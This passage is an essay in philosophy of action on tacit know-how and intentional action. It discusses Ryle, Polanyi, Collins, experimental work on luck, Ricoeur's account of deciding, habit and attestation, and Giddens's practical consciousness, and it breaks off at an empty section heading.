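Ryle had no patience with the suggestion that skilled chess players know the maxims "implicitly". He called it a shuffle, and added that even a player with such knowledge could still be a fool at the board. The related word "tacit" is in wide use, but people use it in at least three senses:

- Unspoken: the agent could say it but doesn't, as with the typist's habit of starting each sentence with a capital.
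- Unspeakable: she could not put it into words if she tried, as with a violinist's feel for the pressure of the bow.
- Unconscious: she is not aware of it, as with the ball players' eye movements.

The violinist is aware of something she cannot describe, but people can also be unaware of things they are able to describe. A typist who watches a film of herself may discover that she lifts her wrist before every capital letter, and then describe the movement easily.

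Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. We can recognise one face among thousands, for example, without being able to say how. His earlier book *Personal Knowledge* (1958) explains how cyclists keep their balance. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve of her path pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the curvature she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed, so at half the speed she must turn four times as sharply. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

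Polanyi thought that such knowledge could be conscious. Someone hammering a nail feels the handle in her palm, but she attends to the nail and relies on the feeling to do so. He called her awareness of the handle "subsidiary" and her awareness of the nail "focal".

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the British sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge by why they remain tacit. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that somebody else lacks it. Collins had earlier studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Somatic tacit knowledge stays tacit because of what human bodies and brains are like. His main example is balancing on a bicycle, and he suggested that people might ride by following Polanyi's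 rule if they could think much faster, or if gravity were so weak that bicycles fell over slowly. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living there. A cyclist in traffic needs it to understand what a driver's glance at a junction means in that city. Collins expects this kind to be the hardest for machines to acquire.

Relational knowledge is unspoken in the sense above, and somatic knowledge is mostly unspeakable, at least for creatures like us. Neither has to be unconscious. Even "unspeakable" may be too strong in some cases. Ryle said that experts can only show what they know, but Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who demonstrates his stance and says, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer has put some of what he knows into words, with the help of his demonstration. It is doubtful that he has put his whole method into words,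 since any one demonstration may include only part of it.

### Does acting on purpose require know-how?

Nearly all intellectualists and their opponents accept that anyone who does something intentionally knows how to do it. This principle explains why the clown tumbles intentionally and the man on the rug does not. In a subtler example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she taps on her cigarette packet without noticing, which infuriates him. She reliably annoys him when she tries to, but she does not know how to annoy him, and it seems wrong to say that she annoys him intentionally.

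Suppose a man with no training has to defuse a bomb. He cuts a wire at random, and the timer stops. He tried to defuse the bomb and succeeded without knowing how, so the case looks like a counterexample to the claim that intentional action requires know-how. John Gibbons denies that the man defuses the bomb intentionally, just as nobody intentionally wins a fair lottery. The man does cut the wire intentionally, but he knows how to do that. Gibbons's judgement seems right, though some people will want to call the defusing intentional because it was not an accident in the way it would have been if the man had tripped over the cable.

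First attempts are a weaker objection than they seem, because a first attempt need not be a guess. The learner with the chart knows which key to press and how to press it. A person may also know a method without knowing the answer. Suppose someone has forgotten the number for a three-dial padlock, which has a thousand combinations. If she tries one number and the lock opens, she was lucky. If she works through them all from 000, she opens it intentionally, and she knew from the start how to open it. If she has time to try only five hundred, it is hard to say whether she knows how to open it, and about as hard to say whether she opens it intentionally if she succeeds. The two judgements become uncertain together, which is some evidence that they are connected.

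Davidson's carbon copier is a harder case for the principle. Kirley credits him with knowing how to make ten copies. A more cautious defender can say that he knows how to press hard and move the pen, which are possible means of making them. The defender can then weaken the principle so that it requires only that whoever does something intentionally either knows how to do it or does it by doing other things that she knows how to do. But the man with the bomb also meets this condition, because he defused it by cutting a wire, which he knew how to do. The weakened principle accommodates the copier but no longer explains what was wrong with the guess.

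Another option is to restrict the principle to basic actions, such as moving a finger, that an agent performs without doing anything else first as a means. Setiya's patient clenches a hand that is recovering from paralysis without believing that she can. It is still natural to say that she never forgot how to clench her fist, so she is a problem for the view that intentional action requires belief, but not for the view that it requires know-how. The restricted principle is hard to refute, partly because it requires so little. There is no method of clenching one's fist that a person might fail to know, and saying that the patient knows how to do it may mean only that she can do it at will.

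Some philosophers would drop the knowledge requirement. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* argues that intentional action requires control over what one does, and that this control excludes the wrong kind of luck but requires neither knowledge of facts nor know-how. A defender of that view could say that the man with the bomb lacked control because of his ignorance.

### Experiments on luck

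So far these verdicts have come mostly from philosophers, who may be influenced by their own theories. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, presented similar cases to people recruited online in the United States. Each participant read one short story in one of two versions. The character succeeded in both, but in the lucky version the success depended on a belief that was true only by accident or was based only on the odds. Participants then rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from −50 to 50: that the character knew the relevant fact, that the character knew how to perform the action, and that the character performed it intentionally.

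In one story, Alvin wants to email whichever colleague has been promoted. He wrongly believes that Ed got the job and that a certain address is Ed's. Susan got the job and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the control version, he correctly believes both things about Susan. In another story, an employee who hates cruises wants to lose a lottery for one. He either picks a number in a fair draw with a million numbers or knows that the draw is rigged in favour of a different number. In a third, a desert guide leads her group towards what looks like water. In the lucky version, it is a mirage that happens to lie in the direction of a hidden pool. Finally, a spy has to send a signal at exactly 4pm and relies on a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

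The table gives the average ratings, with the control version before the lucky one.

| Story | Participants | Knew the fact | Knew how | Did it intentionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email and two similar stories | 478 | 33 / −14 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Losing the lottery | 157 | 42 / 15 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Water in the desert | 159 | 9 / −26 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| The spy's signal | 157 | 40 / −12 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
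| The spy's signal, reworded | 158 | 41 / −13 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

Luck lowered the ratings of intentional action every time. In the email group the drop was 53 points, or 1.85 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of study. Pavese and colleagues chose the later stories to exclude other explanations. One was that Alvin's email reached Susan by a deviant route, much as the nervous signaller's plan made him shake. That explanation doesn't fit the later stories, because nothing interferes with the lottery, and the guide and the spy both carry out their plans.

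Ratings of know-how also fell, though the four-point drop in the spy's case could easily be chance. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants had taken the statement to mean that the spy *usually* knows how to send a signal on time. They reran the study with a statement about what she knew how to do "on Tuesday" and "using her device", and the rating fell by 15 points. Their explanation is plausible, though they came up with it after seeing an unexpected result.

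These results fit the principle that intentional action requires know-how, but they do not establish it. Mediation analysis is a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect runs through others. In the studies where Pavese and colleagues report one, knowledge ratings accounted for part of luck's effect on ratings of intentional action. But they varied only the luck in the stories, so the analysis cannot by itself show that people called the acts unintentional *because* they thought know-how was missing. And in the lucky versions of the lottery and desert stories, participants on average agreed more that the character had acted intentionally than that the character knew how. Averages do not show what any one person thought, but if people strictly treated know-how as necessary for intentional action, we would expect the opposite order.

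Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd told participants about Charlie, who learns to change a lightbulb from the only reliable manual on a library shelf full of fakes. Most agreed that he knew how to change the bulb. Pavese and colleagues reply that participants without philosophical training also tended to say that Charlie knew the method was correct, so they may not have thought his luck undermined any kind of knowledge. Nobody asked participants whether he changed the bulb intentionally. Earlier experiments found that people consider an agent's skill when they decide whether a morally neutral act was intentional, but they may judge harmful acts differently.

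### Know-how without intention

The case of the spy with the stopped clock also bears on the converse claim, that exercising know-how is enough for intentional action. Participants strongly agreed that she knew how to send the signal on time, but agreed much less strongly that she sent it on time intentionally. Kirley can accept this, because he holds only that a success is intentional if it *manifests* the agent's knowledge of how to achieve it, and the spy's success was due to a coincidence.

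Even Kirley's version has to deal with skills that operate whether or not the person who has them wants them to. Someone who knows how to read cannot look at a large advertisement in her own language without reading it, even if she is trying to ignore it. Understanding an overheard remark is similar, although it is not even clear that the listener does anything. Kenneth Parks apparently used his knowledge of how to drive while he was asleep.

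Ryle might have denied that some of these are exercises of know-how. He distinguished drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces skill. A circus seal can perform a complicated trick without intelligence, and a recruit can slope arms without it too. But when the recruit learns to shoot and to read maps, he also learns to recognise and correct his mistakes. (Hubert Dreyfus later argued that real experts no longer follow rules at all.) Ryle's distinction may well exclude Parks, but it does not exclude the reader, who will notice if she has misread a word and look again, or the driver who remembers her blind spot.

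Slips are also a problem for the converse claim. Suppose the typist means to write "thing" but types "think", a word she has typed many thousands of times. She types it quickly and without a wrong letter, and only someone with her skill would make that mistake. Yet she did not type it on purpose, any more than she typed "being" for "begin" on purpose. Kirley could reply that typing "think" was not a success, since she wasn't trying to type it. That seems correct, but it means that know-how is enough for intentional action only when the agent is already trying to do the thing, and so only when her action already has an aim.

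## Ricoeur's practical intentionality

If skill makes a movement intentional only when the person is already trying to do something, we need an account of trying. In *Freedom and Nature*, Paul Ricoeur set out to give one without treating trying as a separate thought accompanying the movement. He sketched parts of the book as a prisoner of war in Germany, where he also translated a work by Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and he defended it as a doctoral thesis in 1950. Husserl held that consciousness is always consciousness of something. Ricoeur asked what a person is conscious of in willing and acting, and answered that it is something for her to do.

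The term "practical intentionality" for this idea may be a commentator's rather than Ricoeur's. Marc-Antoine Vallée uses it in *A Companion to Ricoeur's Freedom and Nature* (2018), edited by Scott Davidson. In the passage Vallée cites, Ricoeur writes that "the power of producing events in the world is a kind of intentional relation".

### Deciding

For Ricoeur, to decide is to intend a future action that I am to do and that is within my power. He called the content of a decision the project. The decision intends this action "emptily", in a sense that comes from Husserl. Someone sitting in her kitchen and thinking of the Eiffel Tower intends it emptily, and seeing the tower fulfils the intention. When a typist decides at breakfast to write back to her landlord after lunch, her intention is also empty, because there is no letter yet. But a decision can be fulfilled only by acting, since the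 letter, unlike the tower, will exist only if she writes it.

The definition separates decisions from wishes and commands. The typist may wish the roof would stop leaking, but that does not depend on her. She may tell her son to post the letter, but then he is the one who has to do it. Vallée adds that a person who forms a project already has some understanding of her strength and abilities. Someone who has never touched a piano can wish to play a sonata tonight but can hardly decide to play one.

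This gives know-how a place in the intention before any skilled movement begins, although the project requires only a *sense* of being able, which can be wrong. The definition also gives a plausible result for the man who stops a bomb by cutting a wire at random. He can decide to cut a wire because that is in his power, but he can only hope to defuse the bomb because that is not in his power in the same way.

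A decision also involves the person who makes it. The French for "I make up my mind" can be *je me décide*, literally "I decide myself". Ricoeur took the reflexive pronoun to reflect something real about deciding: when the typist decides to write, she commits herself as the one who will write. He called this self-imputation. To impute an act to someone normally means to hold that it is hers and that she must answer for it. People mostly impute acts to themselves explicitly when they are with others, as when somebody asks "Who did that?" and a person owns up. Ricoeur thought her answer makes explicit a relation that was already there when she decided.

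She does not have to think about herself for this relation to exist. While she decides, she is thinking about the roofers and Monday, and she is part of the project only as the person who is to write. Purcell (2018), in a review of *A Companion to Ricœur's Freedom and Nature*, quotes Johann Michel: "I am part of what I project, or rather, I am what I project". Purcell explains that the claim is meant to answer an old difficulty about the self. Whenever a person looks for herself in her own experience, she finds that she is aware of something else, and David Hume gave up the search for that reason. Ricoeur looked for the self in what a person sets herself to do.

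Ricoeur's main reason for believing in this implicit relation is that the typist can say "I decided that" without having to find out who did. This is a good reason, but not a conclusive one. John Perry's coffee drinker reaches for her cup without representing herself, because her eyes and arm can only serve her, and one might say that the typist's decisions are hers in the same way, without her having to represent herself. Ricoeur can fairly reply that a person who decides understands that a decision, unlike a command, leaves the action to her. If the typist thought she had decided only that someone should answer the landlord's letter, she would not sit down to write. So a reference to oneself does seem to be part of what one decides, though it is less obvious that it is part of each movement that follows.

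### Acting through the body

Ricoeur thought that a person finishes willing only by acting. A project anticipates an action, and the action tests the project. "If I have not done anything," he wrote, "then I have not yet fully willed". The remark fits a typist who decides every morning for a month to answer her landlord but never does. It is harder to accept for a typist who makes a firm decision at breakfast and then breaks her wrist. Donald Davidson's notion of pure intending seems to describe her well enough. The word "fully" may allow for her case, since Ricoeur could say that she willed as much as anyone can without a chance to act.

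Ricoeur described acting with two terms, "organ" and "pragma". The pragma (Greek for "deed" or "thing done") is the change the agent is trying to bring about. Vallée explains it as the complete answer to the question "What are you doing?" If a woman in a kitchen replies that she is stretching out her arm or moving some flour, the questioner will keep asking until she says she is making a birthday cake. The cake unifies all her movements, and she can stop when it is finished.

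The questions end there because finishing the cake completes the work. She could go on to say that her sister is turning forty, but that is a reason for the work. The test gives a less clear answer for long tasks with parts. The typist finishes a sentence, then the letter, then the business of the roof, and each could count as a pragma while she is occupied with it.

The body is the organ of the act, so a woman typing a letter acts *with* her body, not on it. She would be acting on it if her left hand had gone numb and she lifted it onto the desk with her right. Normally she attends to the letter rather than to her hands. Vallée calls this way of being conscious "nonrepresentative". She may have pictured the finished letter when she planned it, but she doesn't type by checking her fingers against that picture.

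Ricoeur's distinction suggests an answer to whether she presses the g intentionally. Her act is directed at the letter, and the movement of her finger is part of how her body carries the act out. The keystroke is then part of something she does on purpose, but it has no purpose of its own for her. If the g key sticks, however, pressing it becomes the thing to be done, and she may well look for the right finger and push. Whether the ordinary keystroke should be called intentional is still open, but Ricoeur's distinction helps explain why people hesitate to call it that.

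### Skills nobody had to learn

A will that acts through a body depends on what the body can already do. Ricoeur examined three sources of bodily spontaneity, meaning movement that the body produces without detailed orders: preformed skills, emotion and habit. He counted all three as "relatively" involuntary because people cannot create them by deciding to but can make use of them, unlike ageing or having been born.

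Preformed skills are movements that a person can make without learning them, such as following a moving thing with her eyes or reaching towards something that attracts her. Ricoeur contrasted them with reflexes such as blinking, coughing and salivating. A reflex runs in much the same way each time, is easy to isolate and cannot be held back. A child who follows a ball with her gaze may turn her eyes, her head or her whole trunk, depending on where she is sitting. She also responds to what the thing means to her, such as whether it is inviting or threatening, whereas dust makes her blink regardless of what it means to her. Ricoeur wrote that the reflex "is in me but apart from me". A preformed skill is closer to the person, because she can take it up and direct it voluntarily. He said that a baby who reaches in this way knows how to do something "without knowing either my body or the world".

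Ricoeur argued that nobody could learn anything without some skills that are not themselves learned. A teacher can show a child how to hold a pen only because the child can already bring her hand to where she is looking. If she also had to learn how to connect *any* movement with *any* perception, she would have nothing to begin with. This resembles Ryle's regress, which showed that people must be able to use some skills without instructions. Ricoeur also suggests that these skills rest on links between seeing and moving that come with having a human body.

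The argument shows that something must come before learning, but not that it has to be as rich as Ricoeur's examples. He took much of his material from the Gestalt psychologists and other critics of reflex theory who wrote in the first half of the twentieth century. One of his examples of a preformed skill is throwing out the hands in a fall. Paediatricians now call this the parachute reflex, and it appears only in the second half of a baby's first year. Babies also spend months flailing before they reach accurately. So the line between reflex and skill is probably less sharp than he thought, and babies may learn part of what he took to be given, though his point about where learning starts would still hold.

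### Emotion and habit

Ricoeur was interested in emotion here only because it gets people moving. Morales Benito (2023) explains in *El hábito como forma de libertad a la luz de Ricoeur* that Ricoeur thought emotion shakes the body out of its inertia, often before the person has decided anything, and can carry her further than she meant to go. The typist might have left the landlord's letter on the pile for another week if the word "scaffolding" had not given her a jolt. Habit does the opposite, calming the body and getting it used to things. Ricoeur thought each needs the other, because habit tames emotion, which would otherwise be mere agitation, and emotion disturbs habits that would otherwise settle into routine.

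Ricoeur defined habit as an acquired way of being that gives the will new powers. Morales Benito finds three claims in this definition. First, people learn habits, usually on purpose at the start. Second, they "contract" habits, as one contracts an illness or a debt, so that what began as an effort becomes part of the person. Third, a habit is both a kind of knowledge and an ability, which a person would express by saying "I know how" or "I can". Habit is a way of perceiving, thinking or moving rather than a separate kind of activity. Ricoeur also counted tastes and intellectual skills, such as speaking a foreign language, as habits.

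The will has limited control over how a habit forms. A learner can decide to practise a passage forty times, but her hands begin to coordinate at a moment she neither chooses nor notices. Once she has the habit, the movement takes little effort and seems to happen by itself. Ricoeur insisted that she still wants the movement and can still change it. A practised typist can slow down or switch to an unfamiliar keyboard without learning to type again. He thought this plasticity distinguished a habit from a mechanism.

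Jakub Čapek, also in Davidson's *Companion*, gives an example that fits the typist. He cannot say where the letter b is on the keyboard, but he can find it by typing a word that has a b in it. Ricoeur thought that this sort of automatism within a movement is an advantage, because the less a person has to arrange the details, the more easily she can use the whole movement. The typist's ignorance of her own finger movements therefore allows her to think about Monday, and is not a defect in her agency.

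It is different when a movement *starts* automatically. Čapek mentions drivers used to changing gear by hand who, in a car with an automatic gearbox, start to make the old movements without intending to. Ricoeur regarded such cases as a decline. When a person stops attending to what she does, her habits run by themselves and grow rigid, through age as well as inattention. McGuirk quotes him as calling this ossification "a threat inscribed in habit", though Ricoeur thought that habits do not normally end up this way.

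Ricoeur also said that automatism never takes over entirely without some "desertion of consciousness", and that "a will attentive to the task is stronger than any association". This part of his account is less convincing, because if every slip counts as proof that the person's attention had wandered, no slip could count against the claim. We would need some other sign of whether she was attending. The claim also has difficulty explaining the case of Kenneth Parks, who drove across town while sleepwalking, since it is hard to see when or how a sleeping man let his attention lapse.

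### What Ricoeur took from Ravaisson

Much of this came from *Of Habit*, an 1838 treatise by the French philosopher Félix Ravaisson. He defined a habit as a lasting disposition that a change leaves in a being and that prepares the being for further changes. Inanimate things have no habits in this sense. As Aristotle observed, a stone does not learn to rise however often one throws it upward.

Ravaisson's central idea was a "double law". When a living thing repeatedly undergoes a change, the change affects it less and less, but if it brings the change about itself, it does so more and more readily. He thought both effects had one source, and used the way children fall asleep to argue for it. A child who is used to being rocked stops noticing the movement and falls asleep, but wakes up when the rocking stops. If she had simply gone numb to the rocking, its absence should make no difference.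 Ravaisson concluded that some hidden activity in the body had come to expect the rocking and even to need it. He found the same activity in practised movements, which begin before a person wills them. He then argued by analogy that all of nature, down to plants and crystals, contains a fainter version of what people know in themselves as habit.

Ricoeur agreed with Ravaisson that a habit is spontaneous rather than mechanical, and that it involves an intelligence the person does not reflect on, but he did not follow Ravaisson in extending this idea to crystals. He also refused to call it habit when someone merely gets used to a noise, because she has not gained any new ability. Above all, he denied that habits create desires. On his view, the so-called force of habit is only an existing need being satisfied in the easiest way. For example, a man who goes to the same café every day wants coffee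 and company, and habit determines where he gets them.

That account is sensible for the café example but not for the gearbox. The driver's hand goes to a lever that is not there, and no need of his explains the movement. Ravaisson could say that the habit has become a tendency in its own right. Ricoeur had to treat the movement as a lapse, which therefore tells us little about what habit is. This may seem natural to someone who already accepts Ricoeur's definition of habit as a power of the will, but it will not persuade anyone else.

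Čapek objects more generally that Ricoeur announced that the voluntary and the involuntary make sense only in relation to each other, but nearly always explained the involuntary in terms of the will, asking what a habit is good for. According to Purcell, Čapek tentatively suggests that Ricoeur might have done better to treat habit as the relation between the voluntary and the involuntary, rather than as something involuntary. Purcell thinks Ricoeur had a motive for resisting this. Ravaisson allowed habitual activity to go on without awareness, and so without guidance by reasons. If habit were the basic relation, human beings would not be fundamentally reasonable.

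The objection is right that "involuntary", even qualified by "relatively", is a strange word for habit. Someone decides to acquire a skill, works at it for years, adjusts it as she goes, and forms plans that she could not have formed without it. Morales Benito argues that habit is for Ricoeur a genuine form of freedom, which people achieve through necessity and not in spite of it. This reading fits Ricoeur's descriptions of habit better than the classification in his table of contents does. But if habit were the relation itself, the hand that reaches for the missing lever would be as good an example of agency as the hand that types the letter, and Ricoeur was surely right to want to distinguish them.

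### The missing "who"

Forty years later, Ricoeur returned to action in *Oneself as Another* (1990), this time debating English-language philosophers. By his account, Anscombe and Davidson overlooked the "who" because both started from the difference between actions and other events. They asked which descriptions make an event an action and what sort of reason explains it. For Davidson, an action is an event that a person's beliefs and desires cause in the right way, so the person seems to be little more than the place where this causation happens.

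Ricoeur replied that nobody fully understands one of the questions "what?", "why?" and "who?" without the others, but that "who?" still differs from "why?" Asking why the typist wrote to her landlord leads to the roof, then to the damp in the bedroom and her worries about her chest, with no obvious last answer. The question of who wrote the letter ends with her name, and no further information about her motives could answer it.

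The complaint fits Davidson better than Anscombe. Anscombe's agent knows what she is doing in a way that no onlooker does, and this already answers the question of who is acting. Ricoeur knew about this knowledge without observation, but he objected that Anscombe used it to sort events into kinds and did not go on to ask about the person who has it.

Ricoeur's own answer relied on what he called attestation, a person's confidence that she is the one acting and that she is able to act. He described it as belief *in* something rather than belief *that* something is so, like trust in a witness. A witness cannot prove that she is truthful, and only further, more credible testimony can win over someone who distrusts her. Attestation likewise has no guarantee, and its opposite is suspicion rather than falsehood.

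The typist can describe herself as typing sixty words a minute, and her employer can check this with a stopwatch. She could also have read it in her own file, much as Perry learned about a shopper from a trail of sugar. By contrast, she shows her confidence that she can deal with the landlord by sitting down to write, and it would be odd to assess that confidence for accuracy as one would a typing speed.

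Attestation would be too strong a condition on every intentional act. Kirley's dancer has no confidence in her difficult move, yet she performs it intentionally when she succeeds. She presumably has some confidence that she can dance, or she would not have gone on stage. This suggests reading attestation as a requirement that agents have some trust in their general power to act, rather than confidence in each act. Ricoeur's interest in promises, responsibility and the course of a whole life supports that reading.

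In these later writings the "I can" covers speaking, acting, telling the story of one's life and answering for one's acts, and Ricoeur eventually added remembering and promising. Wolff (2013), in *Compétences et moyens de l'homme capable à la lumière de l'incapacité*, objects that Ricoeur said a great deal about these abilities but very little about how good people are at them or what equipment they use. Every ability, Wolff adds, also brings inabilities. An Australian child who learns to form English vowels in one way finds it harder to form them in another, and a microscope shows detail but narrows the view. "I can" therefore always means that I can do a particular thing, up to a point. Ricoeur partly admitted the gap when he wrote that neglecting what people cannot do would be open to criticism in a study of the psychology or teaching of these abilities.

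Wolff seems to be right, and the gap matters for anyone who wants a theory of tacit know-how from Ricoeur. Ricoeur's 1950 book gives a detailed account of skill, but his 1990 book largely replaces it with confidence in one's abilities, and a person can be confident of an ability she lacks.

*Oneself as Another* addresses the size of actions, which the idea of the pragma had left vague. Ricoeur argued that philosophers of action had concentrated on short episodes, such as raising an arm, whereas people mostly act within practices such as farming, chess, medicine and music. A farmer ploughs, sows and harvests, and each of these includes smaller actions. Some of these actions are connected as means to ends. Other connections depend on rules that define what an action counts as. For example, pushing a small piece of wood across a board is a chess move only because of the rules of chess.

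Practices belong in turn to what Ricoeur called life plans, which are large, rather vague projects such as having a profession or bringing up a family. Plans and practices shape each other. A woman who wants to be a doctor takes up certain practices for that reason, and what she learns from them about her abilities may lead her to want something else. No one keeps a life plan constantly in mind, so a person can act in light of one for years without representing it at the time, as the typist does with the letter.

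### A pianist at a wedding

In March a pianist agrees to play Schubert's Impromptu in G-flat at a friend's wedding in June. She does not know the piece yet, but she knows how she learns pieces, and three months is enough. Playing it is therefore in her power, so she can decide to do it, while another guest could only wish to. The wedding is still empty in Ricoeur's sense because it is only a date in a diary. If her friend later asks who agreed to play, she will say that she did, without needing to check the diary.

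In April she slowly and very deliberately works out the fingering and writes some of it into the score. When she looks at a key, her hand goes to it, through a link between eye and hand that no piano teacher gave her. She can't make the notes join up at will. She can only repeat them, until one morning the broken chords under the melody come automatically. By May she has stopped reading the fingering numbers. She has contracted the piece, as Ricoeur would put it, and can attend to how loud the melody should be.

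In June her heart is pounding as she walks to the piano. The fright makes her alert, and it would also make her rush if her hands did not have a settled way of beginning. She has no proof that the performance will go well, and sitting down to play is her attestation that she can do it. She is playing the impromptu for her friends, and her hands are the organ of that action. If a child asked her which finger plays the fourth note, she might have to try it out on the tablecloth. Her chords count as a performance, rather than a test of the instrument as they would in a piano shop, because of a practice she shares with her guests. She has a place in that practice because years ago she decided to keep music in her life without making a living from it.

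Near the end, the opening melody returns but continues differently. She is looking at the bride, and her hands play the earlier continuation. The mistake is fluent and well formed, and she hears it at once and finds her way back. For Ricoeur, this is habit acting without her, but only because she had turned her attention away and left the playing to habit. That would explain why she says afterwards "I went wrong there" and does not blame her fingers. His account describes her case well, whether or not he is right that every slip works like this.

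Ricoeur requires an implicit self-relation. The piece must be hers to play from the moment she decides, and it must remain her doing while her mind is on the melody. He would not require her to think "I am now playing the impromptu" at any point. The relation holds for the performance, and for single notes only because they belong to it. An adult who has this relation to her action can normally explain the action when asked. Ricoeur expected this, since he identified the pragma by the answer she would give. But her answer reports an aim that her playing already had, so she would have been playing Schubert on purpose even if the guests had never asked.

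## Giddens's practical consciousness, and how it differs from Ricoeur's view

Ricoeur's pianist decided in March what she would play in June, but much of what people do in a day doesn't begin with a decision. A man meets a neighbour on the stairs, nods, stops at the usual distance, waits until she has finished speaking and says "Fine, thanks" when she asks how he is. He decided none of this, and he couldn't say in centimetres what the usual distance is. Giddens thought that social life consists largely of such conduct, and he wanted a theory in which people know a great deal about what they do but put little of it into words. He thought social theorists had misdescribed social life, some by writing as if social forces controlled people without their knowledge, and others by writing as if a society were simply whatever its members took it to be.

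### Monitoring, grounds and motives

Giddens's model of the agent has three layers, with reflexive monitoring at the top. The man on the stairs keeps track of what he and his neighbour are doing and where the steps are, and he expects her to do the same. Giddens uses "reflexive" in a broader sense than "self-conscious", because this tracking runs through a person's conduct whether or not he is thinking about himself.

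Giddens called the layer below it the rationalization of action. He meant that people routinely and without fuss keep up an understanding of the grounds of what they do, not that they invent respectable reasons afterwards, which is the everyday sense of "rationalize". The typist knows all along that she is writing because the roof leaks. He insisted that having this understanding is different from stating one's reasons, and even from being able to state them.

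The bottom layer is motivation, the wants that prompt people to act. Monitoring and rationalization go on all the time, but motives seldom bear directly on conduct unless something breaks the routine. They mostly supply overall plans. The typist wants a dry bedroom, so she plans to get the roof mended, and she needs no further want for each sentence of her letter. Giddens concluded that much daily conduct is "not directly motivated".

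He thought of all three as continuing processes. He described action as a flow, using *durée*, Henri Bergson's word for time as people live through it. He held that an "act" exists only once somebody attends to a stretch of the flow and describes it. If he is right, nobody can count the things the typist does between "The" and "Monday" until somebody asks about one of them.

Giddens makes a separate division based on awareness. Discursive consciousness covers what people can say about what they do and why, and practical consciousness covers what they know about how to go on but cannot directly put into words. The unconscious, in a sense close to Freud's, consists of wants and thoughts that repression keeps out of consciousness or lets in only in distorted form. Giddens replaced Freud's ego, super-ego and id with these three because he thought Freud's scheme had no proper place for practical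 consciousness.

Giddens held that no barrier separates practical from discursive consciousness, though repression is a real barrier. The practical and the discursive differ only as what people simply do differs from what they can also say, and the line between them shifts with training and from one person to another. Most native speakers of English say "the big red bus" and never "the red big bus", but can't state the rule. Someone who trains as a language teacher learns to state it and has no repression to overcome in doing so. By contrast, a man who is late for every lunch with his brother may sincerely give his friends a reason each time, such as a missed bus or a telephone call. If he has repressed his resentment of his brother, training in self-description will not reveal it. Giddens allowed for such cases, since he thought that competent people can nearly always report their intentions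 and reasons but not necessarily their motives.

Giddens illustrated practical knowledge with an example from Wittgenstein, in which one person writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and another has to continue the series. The formula is n² + n − 1, so the next term is 41. Understanding the series means being able to continue it, which a person may do without having the formula in mind, while someone who can recite the formula may still not know how to go on. Giddens thought that most rules of social life are like this, including those for taking turns in conversation, and that such trivial-looking procedures shape more of daily life than many laws do. Someone who puts a rule into words is interpreting an existing practice, and her words may change how people apply the rule.

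Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, had his students break rules of this kind on purpose. When an acquaintance asked one of them "How are you?", the student asked whether the question was about his health, finances, school work or peace of mind. The acquaintance went red and lost his temper. Giddens cited these experiments to show how strongly people hold each other to minor features of conversation. They also show that people can recognise a breach of a rule they have probably never formulated.

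### Doing a thing and doing it on purpose

Many philosophers define agency through intention. Giddens thought this definition gets some of its appeal from atypical examples such as suicide, which nobody can commit unintentionally. He also rejected Davidson's weaker version, which requires everything a person does to be intentional under at least one description. For him, agency concerns people's ability to do things. An event is a person's doing if she could have acted differently at any phase of it and it would not have happened without her.

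Giddens separated doing from intending by imagining someone who, as a malicious joke, sets a cup of coffee on its saucer at an angle that will probably make it spill. A second person picks up the cup and spills the coffee without intending to. The joker intended the coffee to spill but did not spill it.

The case shows that a person can intend a result and get it without being the one who did it. It is weaker against Davidson, who can say that the victim spilled the coffee intentionally under the description "picking up the cup". The typist's drumming is a better example for Giddens. She can stop at any moment, so it is something she does, yet there seems to be no description under which she does it on purpose. His test needs some tightening, though, because the joker passes it too. The coffee would not have spilled without him, and he could have acted differently. The victim differs from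 the joker because her movement spilled the coffee, so the test has to rely on people's control over their own bodies, which Giddens did treat as basic to action.

A blink falls outside agency because it is only a reaction and doesn't depend on understanding one's situation. Giddens used the blink to correct sociologists who describe people under pressure as if they were only reacting too. A clerk who must clock in at eight or lose her job may say she has no choice, but she sets her alarm, catches the bus and clocks in because she understands her situation.

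Giddens calls an act intentional if the agent knows or believes that it will have a certain quality or outcome and uses this knowledge to bring it about. If a woman turns on a light without knowing that a prowler is nearby, she alerts him unintentionally, as in the earlier burglar example. If she has seen him but turns on the light only to find her glasses, she still alerts him unintentionally, because she doesn't use her knowledge that the light will alert him. If she turns on the light to scare him off, she alerts him intentionally. In all three cases, alerting him is probably something she does. If a policeman then catches the prowler and he spends a year in prison, Giddens would not count that as something she does, because too much of it depends on other people and on chance.

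Giddens's definition requires the agent to use her knowledge, which has an odd result for Anscombe's man at the pump. He knows about the poison but makes no use of that knowledge, so by this definition he does not poison the household intentionally. The definition may capture purpose better than responsibility. It also excludes Davidson's carbon copier, who doesn't believe that he is making ten copies. Giddens might not have minded these results. He remarked that philosophers had written a great deal about intentional activity, and he was at least as interested in what people bring about without intending it.

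Giddens gives one example of a woman who speaks correct English. She does so intentionally, but by speaking it she also helps to keep the language in use without intending to. Yet she can speak English tomorrow only because many people have been doing the same.

By Giddens's definition, if she speaks correctly on purpose, she must be using knowledge of what is correct, yet she cannot state most of it. She puts an s in "the roofer comes" and leaves it off in "the roofers come", though she may never have heard of the third person singular. So the knowledge that makes an act intentional can apparently be practical, though Giddens did not say this explicitly. A stricter reader could reply that she intends only to speak English, which she can report. That may be so, but then whether she adds the s on purpose is as doubtful as whether the typist hits the g on purpose.

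### What people can say if asked

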